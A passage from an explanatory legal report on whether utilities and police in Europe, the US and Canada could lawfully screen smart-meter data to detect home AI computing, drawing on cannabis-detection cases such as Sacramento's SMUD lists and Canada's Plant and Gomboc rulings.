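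Condition 47 has a separate exception for theft, but it doesn't allow a general search. Ofgem's *Modification of Electricity Supply Standard Licence Conditions 47 and 51* (2022) requires "reasonable grounds to suspect" theft at the particular premises. The exception also covers only readings for periods of a day or longer, and the supplier must record why it applied. If a supplier's feeder meter showed an unexplained loss on one street, the supplier would have reason to look further, but perhaps not yet to suspect any one house.

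### If a regulator ordered the search by statute

If parliament passed a law requiring suppliers to search their customers' readings for sustained computing, suppliers could use legal obligation as their legal basis. In Britain, condition 47 already lets suppliers use daily and half-hourly readings to comply with a licence condition or legal requirement, so Ofgem or the government might need to change little of the licence text. But suppliers would still not have half-hourly readings from every home.

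Under the GDPR and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, the law itself would have to pursue an important public aim, be clear enough for people to foresee its effects, and go no further than necessary. A 2022 case concerned the Latvian tax authority's demand that a website provide details of car advertisements, including sellers' phone numbers. The Court of Justice accepted that an authority could make such a demand under a clear law, but only for data it needed and for no longer than strictly necessary.

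A government could argue that dangerous AI is a serious enough threat to justify examining everyone's readings, but the readings would achieve little. In the earlier example, a search with a 1% false-alarm rate that found most of the 41 linked homes would also wrongly flag about 10,000 others. Judges would probably ask whether the government could have used chip-sale records or neighbourhood totals instead.

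A narrower law would be easier to justify. It might cover only loads above 10 kW and require that the test run inside the meter, that negative results be deleted at once and that other evidence be obtained before an inspection. This would produce fewer false alarms but miss computing spread over many homes. Once the regulator received data about identifiable homes, it would also have its own duties under the GDPR.

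### If police asked about one address

Police who suspect someone of running stolen AI chips in a particular house might ask the supplier for three months of readings. This is the easiest request to justify, because it concerns one household and the suspicion did not come from meter data.

In the EU, the GDPR governs the supplier's decision to give meter readings to the police. The supplier needs a legal ground, which a binding order would provide. The Law Enforcement Directive of 2016 governs how the police use the readings. National law must give the police the task for which they use the data, and the data must be necessary and not excessive. The police must also distinguish as far as possible between suspects and other people, which matters here because the readings also reflect the electricity use of the suspect's family.

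Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights applies in both the EU and Britain. It allows a public authority to interfere with private life or the home only if doing so has a basis in law and is necessary for an aim such as preventing crime. *Smart meters and the information panopticon* (Savirimuthu, 2013) criticized the British government for relying on data-protection principles and neglecting this right. A police request for meter data can be disproportionate, and so breach Article 8, even if the supplier follows its data-protection procedures correctly.

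Whether police need a judge's approval is less settled. The EDPS advised legislators to require a judicial warrant or an adequate legal equivalent, as for entering a home. In Britain, the Data Protection Act 2018 lets a supplier disclose data voluntarily if refusing would be likely to prejudice an investigation. A cautious supplier might still insist on a court order, particularly for half-hourly readings.

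The supplier may also have less data than the police want. A long-standing customer may have limited the supplier to monthly readings, although a British smart meter itself stores 13 months of half-hourly readings. It isn't clear that police could make the supplier retrieve those from the meter without a court order.

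## Search and utility-privacy law in the United States and Canada

No North American court appears to have ruled on a search of meter readings for home computing, but American and Canadian courts have ruled several times on searches for cannabis. Indoor growers run powerful lamps for much of the day, so police have long asked electricity companies about homes that use a lot of power. These cases are the closest legal precedent for a search for home computing.

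The United States has no general privacy law like the GDPR. Residents who object to a search of their readings mostly rely on state law or on the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable government searches.

### Naperville's 15-minute readings

Naperville, a city near Chicago, owns its electricity utility. An $11 million federal grant helped it replace residents' meters with smart meters that recorded electricity use every 15 minutes, and it kept the readings for up to three years. Residents could ask for a meter without wireless transmission, but that meter recorded just as much. A residents' group sued, and in *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, held that collecting the readings was a search, but a reasonable one.

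The Seventh Circuit relied on *Kyllo*, a 2001 Supreme Court ruling that police had searched a house by measuring its heat with a thermal camera. The camera showed only that something inside was giving off a lot of heat. According to the residents, 15-minute meter readings showed when people were at home, asleep or eating, and which appliances they used. The Seventh Circuit added that police could use the readings to identify grow lights more confidently than with a thermal camera, and could do so for many homes over many years.

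The case ended before trial, so the judges had to assume the residents' claims were true and did not test how much 15-minute readings reveal. The research described earlier supports the claims about absences and daily routines better than the claim about appliances.

*Kyllo* also applies only to technology that is not "in general public use", and the judges thought smart meters were still too uncommon in 2018 to meet that description. Kerr (2018) noted in *Public Utility's Recording of Home Energy Consumption Every 15 Minutes* that the ruling might hold only until the meters became common. By the end of 2023, 77% of American residential meters were advanced, so a city could now argue that the ruling is out of date. Residents could reply that, although most people have a smart meter, hardly anyone uses one to observe somebody else's home.

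Naperville won because the Fourth Amendment allows reasonable searches. The court gave several reasons for finding this one reasonable:

- Utility staff, not police, collected and reviewed the readings, and they had no intention of prosecuting anyone.
- Nobody entered the home.
- Using a lot of electricity was not a crime.
- The city's own rules stopped the utility from giving readings to police without a warrant or court order.
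- Smart meters helped the utility to restore power faster, cut costs and charge different prices at different times.

The judges warned that they might decide differently if a city took readings at shorter intervals, or if police or other officials could get the data more easily. The ruling would probably still cover a utility that used its readings to find overloaded transformers. If the utility searched them for AI computing on behalf of a regulator or the police, the first of these reasons would no longer apply, and the fourth probably wouldn't either. If a law also made some home computing illegal, the risk of prosecution would count against the search.

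### When police get the readings from a utility

Under the third-party rule, people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else. The Supreme Court applied this rule to bank records in 1976 and to dialled phone numbers in 1979. In *United States v. McIntyre* (2011), a federal appeals court ruled that police had not needed a warrant to get a customer's ordinary meter readings from a utility.

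The Supreme Court narrowed the rule in June 2018 with *Carpenter v. United States*. Police had obtained 127 days of a suspect's phone-location records from phone companies without a warrant. The justices held, five to four, that this was a search. They reasoned that the records detailed the suspect's movements, and that people don't really choose to share such records, because they can hardly manage without a phone. The majority described its decision as narrow and left the 1970s rulings in place.

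Two months later, the Seventh Circuit applied the same reasoning to electricity, saying that people do not accept near-constant monitoring merely by having electricity at home. That statement has limited weight as precedent because Naperville's own utility had collected the readings and no third party was involved.

Most American households buy electricity from a private company. The Fourth Amendment restricts only the government, so a private company that records 15-minute readings for its own purposes is not conducting a search. But when police ask the company for those readings, they are asking a third party separate from the government, so they can cite *McIntyre* to support the request, while the customer can cite *Carpenter* to oppose it.

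A customer's argument under *Carpenter* is stronger for a year of 15-minute readings than for a monthly total, because the readings reveal much more. However, a court might decide that *Carpenter* doesn't extend to meters, because they don't follow people from place to place as phones do. The Supreme Court has not settled the question. If a government agency ordered a private utility to screen its customers, the utility might count as the government's agent, and the screening could then be a search.

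### How Sacramento's police found high-use homes

The Sacramento Municipal Utility District (SMUD), a publicly owned utility in California, gave police lists of high-use homes for about ten years. The City of Sacramento's *Opposition to Petition for Writ of Mandate* (2025) traces the practice to about 2014, when a police captain was looking for a way to deal with violent crime and dangerous wiring in houses used to grow cannabis. In its latest form, the process worked like this:

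1. About every three months, police asked SMUD for all homes in certain zip codes (postal areas) that had used at least 2,800 kWh in the previous month.
2. SMUD sent back names, addresses and monthly totals, and city staff removed homes outside the city limits.
3. SMUD checked which of the remaining homes had a 12-hour or 18-hour pattern of use. Growers typically light young plants for 18 hours a day and mature ones for 12.
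4. Police usually sent a warning letter to homes on the final list that had used less than 8,000 kWh. The letter gave residents 30 days to correct any violation. Police investigated homes above 8,000 kWh without a warning, and asked for a search warrant if they found enough evidence.

The threshold fell a long way over the years. The table combines the city's account with two sources from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that later sued. One is EFF's summary of the case, and the other is the *Stipulation Regarding Voluminous Evidence* (2025), a log of requests that EFF and the city agreed on.

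| Period | Monthly threshold in police requests |
|---|---|
| 2014 | 7,000 kWh |
| 2015–2016 | 5,000 kWh |
| 2017 | 4,000 or 5,000 kWh, depending on the request |
| From 2022 (city) or 2023 (EFF) | 2,800 kWh |

The City of Sacramento explained that growers had switched to more efficient equipment, so police had to lower the threshold to keep finding them. A lower threshold also flags more large houses and more homes with heat pumps or air conditioners. According to the log, one officer told SMUD in 2016 that he would accept a figure below 5,000 kWh if it would "still almost guarantee a grow". In August 2017, a request for three zip codes with a threshold of 4,000 kWh returned 286 addresses. In April 2018, SMUD listed 403 addresses in one zip code.

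EFF counts more than 33,000 tips to police over a decade. The number of homes must be smaller, because many homes appeared more than once. For example, a month after listing the 403 addresses, SMUD made a new list of 369 in the same zip code.

None of these figures shows how often the suspicions were right. The city's expert calculated that nearly 97% of investigations into illegal growing had begun with SMUD's data, which shows how much the police relied on the lists but not what share of the listed homes contained cannabis. SMUD's analysts acknowledged that air conditioning, a heat pump or a large house could explain high use. One analyst had used 3,500 kWh at home the month before, enough to pass the later threshold.

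### A wrong suspicion and the claims of bias

One of the people who sued, Alfonso Nguyen, uses more electricity than average because of a spinal injury. According to EFF, sheriff's deputies came to his home after a mistaken tip from SMUD, accused him of growing cannabis, which he had never done, and demanded to search the house. They threatened to arrest him when he refused.

EFF also accused SMUD and the police of targeting Asian residents. It cited messages in which SMUD analysts described one home as "4k, Asian" and called another suspicious because "multiple Asians have reported there". Police sent their warning letters only in English and Chinese.

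In its *Opposition to Petitioners' Verified Writ of Mandate* (2025), SMUD denied any bias. It said one message was part of an exchange about a tip that had already described the suspects as Asian, and it questioned whether the other message was authentic. EFF also claimed that police had removed names that didn't sound Asian from a 2018 list before asking for more information. SMUD replied that it had no part in choosing those names and that EFF had "all but abandoned" the discrimination claim.

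The messages suggest that at least one analyst treated ethnicity as relevant to suspicion, but there are too few to show how common this was. A better test would compare the residents police investigated with everyone who had similar electricity use. The court did not settle the question because neither of the two claims it decided was about discrimination.

### The lawsuit and the ruling

EFF and a law firm sued SMUD and the city in September 2022 on behalf of Nguyen, another resident named Khurshid Khoja, and the Asian American Liberation Network, a community group. The plaintiffs claimed that the lists violated the California constitution's ban on unreasonable searches. They also brought a claim under section 8381 of the state's Public Utilities Code, which generally forbids publicly owned utilities from disclosing customers' electricity data.

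SMUD replied that another state law required it to share the data when police asked in connection with an "ongoing investigation". SMUD's own request form already had a statement to that effect printed on it. The utility also argued that:

- it owned the data
- customers had agreed to the sharing by accepting its privacy policy
- anyone who objected could pay $145, plus $14 a month, for a meter that didn't transmit readings
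- hourly readings were too infrequent to raise privacy concerns

The last argument is weak because, in the Austrian study described earlier, hourly readings predicted how many people lived in a home nearly as well as 15-minute ones.

On November 20, 2025, Judge Shelleyanne Chang ruled that SMUD had violated section 8381. Police had regularly asked for data on whole zip codes without any report or other evidence of a particular crime, and she held that this practice was not an ongoing investigation. She also did not accept SMUD's arguments about ownership and consent, according to EFF's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Attorney's Fees and Costs* (2026). At the hearing, she had called the practice "a dragnet for all the users within a particular zip code".

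The residents won only part of their case. The Sacramento County Superior Court's *Judgment Granting in Part and Denying in Part Peremptory Writ of Mandate* (2026), dated January 8, rejected the constitutional claim and all claims against the city, and found that the community group had no standing to sue. The city had argued that residents have no reasonable expectation of privacy in a monthly total, and that it never received the detailed readings. EFF objected that SMUD had searched the hourly readings at the request of police and passed on what it found. The same dispute would arise if a utility searched for computers and gave police only a list of flagged homes.

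The judgment orders SMUD to stop giving police customer data by zip code under the investigation exception when there is no ongoing investigation. It does not stop SMUD from analyzing its own readings or from answering a request about one suspected home. Because it is a trial court decision, it does not bind other California courts, although other utilities will probably take note.

In March 2026, the residents' lawyers asked for about $2.1 million in fees and costs for more than four years' work, which included nearly 100,000 pages of documents. EFF has since published court papers including a ruling on fees that became final on May 22 and a final report on compliance with a court order, dated May 28. Both appear to belong to this case. Police stopped requesting the lists after a final request in November 2024.

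### Whether a graphics card would reach the threshold

An RTX 5090 running at its full 575 W for a month uses:

0.575 kW × 730 hours ≈ 420 kWh

That is 15% of Sacramento's lowest threshold. An average American home uses roughly 900 kWh a month, so the card would bring its total to about 1,320 kWh, less than half of 2,800. The table shows some larger loads, using the power figures from earlier sections:

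| Load running all month | Load alone | With an average home | Above 2,800 kWh? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One RTX 5090 card | 420 kWh | 1,320 kWh | No |
| Four whole computers with that card | 1,840 kWh | 2,740 kWh | Just below |
| Five whole computers with that card | 2,300 kWh | 3,200 kWh | Yes |
| One bitcoin mining machine | 2,370 kWh | 3,270 kWh | Yes |
| Servers with 16 H100 chips | 13,100 kWh | 14,000 kWh | Yes |

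Whether a home running one or two cards passes Sacramento's threshold depends more on its other electricity use than on the computer. A large house that already uses 2,500 kWh would pass with one card, while a small flat would remain far below the threshold. If 41 average homes each ran one card to train a model together, they could exceed the draft treaty's limit on clusters without any of them reaching the threshold.

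SMUD's check for lighting patterns would probably have excluded homes that run computers day and night, because it selected homes with a 12-hour or 18-hour pattern of use. Growers' lamps run on timers, which gives cannabis a more distinctive signature than constant computing. Nobody has shown that the Sacramento lists were accurate, but even if they were, a search for computers would probably be less accurate.

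### Disclosure rules in California and other states

Section 8381 covers California's publicly owned utilities, and a parallel section, 8380, covers its private electricity companies. In 2011, the state's utilities regulator set more detailed rules for the three largest private companies. They may generally disclose an identifiable customer's smart-meter data to police only under a warrant or court order that names the customer. If they receive a subpoena (a legal demand for records that usually needs no judge's approval), they must normally tell the customer and allow seven days to contest it. They must treat a request for real-time readings like a wiretap, which is harder to get approved than an ordinary search.

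If California police wanted a list of every home with a constant 500 W load, they could not name the customers in advance, because the purpose of the request would be to identify them.

Other states protect the data in different ways:

- In Washington, police who want a customer's records from a publicly owned electricity utility must state in writing that they suspect that particular person of a crime. They must also reasonably believe that the records could help to confirm or dispel the suspicion. This rules out a request like Sacramento's.
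- Texas law says that data from advanced meters belong to the customer, the opposite of what SMUD argued in California. Ownership doesn't by itself stop police from getting the data with a warrant.
- Colorado's utility regulator has allowed companies to release combined data without customers' consent if the total covers at least 15 customers and none of them accounts for more than 15% of it. A total for 15 homes could reveal a mining machine, but a machine that used more than 15% of the total would prevent the release.
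- New Hampshire requires the property owner's written consent before a utility installs a meter that monitors or communicates with appliances in the home.

The third-party rule matters most in states with few specific rules. A private utility there might be free to give police the readings without a warrant, unless its own privacy policy or a court prevented it.

### Canada: Plant and Gomboc

Section 8 of Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms protects people against unreasonable search or seizure, much as the Fourth Amendment does. The Supreme Court of Canada has applied it to electricity records twice, both times in cases from Calgary.

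In *R v Plant* (1993), police received an anonymous tip about cannabis in a house. An officer looked up its electricity use on a terminal linked to the city utility's computer and found it was four times the average of two similar houses. The majority held that checking the records was not a search under section 8. In its view, the Charter protects a "biographical core" of information that tends to reveal intimate details of a person's life, and total electricity use isn't part of it. Justice McLachlin disagreed on this point because she thought the records could reveal how many people lived in a house and what they were probably doing there. Later research on smart meters supports her, though the records in 1993 were much less detailed than today's.

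*R v Gomboc* (2010) involved more detailed data. Officers had noticed signs of a growing operation, including condensation on the windows, and asked the utility to attach a recorder to the supply line. It showed when the house used electricity, and the pattern matched grow lights. The police had no warrant for the recorder. The court allowed the evidence by seven votes to two, but the seven judges disagreed about why:

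- Four thought that the data revealed too little about life in the home for the resident to have a reasonable expectation of privacy.
- Three thought that the data would normally deserve protection. But an Alberta regulation let utilities share customer information with police unless the customer had asked them not to, and Gomboc had not asked.

Counting the two dissenters, five of the nine judges thought that a record of when a home uses electricity could be private. *Gomboc* therefore supports police use of smart-meter data less strongly than the seven-to-two vote suggests, especially in provinces without a regulation like Alberta's.

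In *R v Orlandis-Habsburgo* (2017), a utility noticed a suspicious pattern of use at one home and sent the data to police, with whom it had an established arrangement. Unlike the court in *Plant*, Ontario's Court of Appeal held that the residents had a reasonable expectation of privacy in the data and that the police had breached section 8 by obtaining and using the data without a warrant. It still admitted the evidence. The case resembles a search for computing more closely than *Plant* does, because the suspicion began with the utility's own analysis rather than a tip.

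### British Columbia's inspections

British Columbia went further than Sacramento by writing bulk disclosure into law. Since 2006, its municipalities have been able to ask electricity distributors for the addresses of homes with unusually high consumption. The threshold was 93 kWh a day, about three times the provincial average. This is roughly 2,830 kWh a month, almost the same as Sacramento's lowest threshold. Inspectors, often accompanied by police, then visited the homes to look for dangerous wiring.

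One RTX 5090 uses 13.8 kWh a day, which would bring an average home to only about 45 kWh. A mining machine uses 78 kWh a day and would bring the same home to 109 kWh, enough to qualify for an inspection.

In 2007, an inspection team came to the home of Jason Arkinstall and Jennifer Green in Surrey, near Vancouver. The couple would admit the electrical inspectors but not the police officers with them. The team would not go in without the police, and the city had the power cut off. In *Arkinstall v. City of Surrey* (2010), British Columbia's Court of Appeal ruled that inspecting homes under the scheme without a warrant breached section 8 of the Charter. The government argued that the inspections were for safety, but the court thought residents were still entitled to have a judge or other independent official authorize entry in advance.

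The ruling required British Columbia's municipalities to get consent or a warrant before entering a home, but it left the disclosure of consumption records in place, so they could still find out which homes used the most electricity.

### What police would need before searching for a computer

Courts have been much more willing to accept inquiries about one suspected home than screening of a whole area. In *Plant* and *Gomboc*, police already suspected a particular house before they obtained its electricity data. In Sacramento they suspected nobody in particular, which is why SMUD lost under state law. But the Ontario court objected to police getting data about a single home, and British Columbia's law allowed a list of all high-use homes, though inspectors needed further authority to enter a home on that list.

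A search for AI computing would begin as Sacramento's did, with many homes and no suspect. If an American utility flagged homes with a new constant load, the police would need a warrant to search one of them. The warrant would require probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the search would find evidence of a crime. In the earlier example of one million homes with a 1% false-alarm rate, only 8% of the flagged homes had a sustained computing load. Judges don't attach a number to probable cause, but a flag this unreliable would almost certainly not be enough on its own.

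Police looking for cannabis could name the crime they suspected, but running a computer at full power for a month is legal in both countries. Even a perfectly accurate flag would therefore not be evidence of a crime unless a new law banned some of that computing. If a law banned only large training runs, police would still need separate evidence of what the computer was doing.
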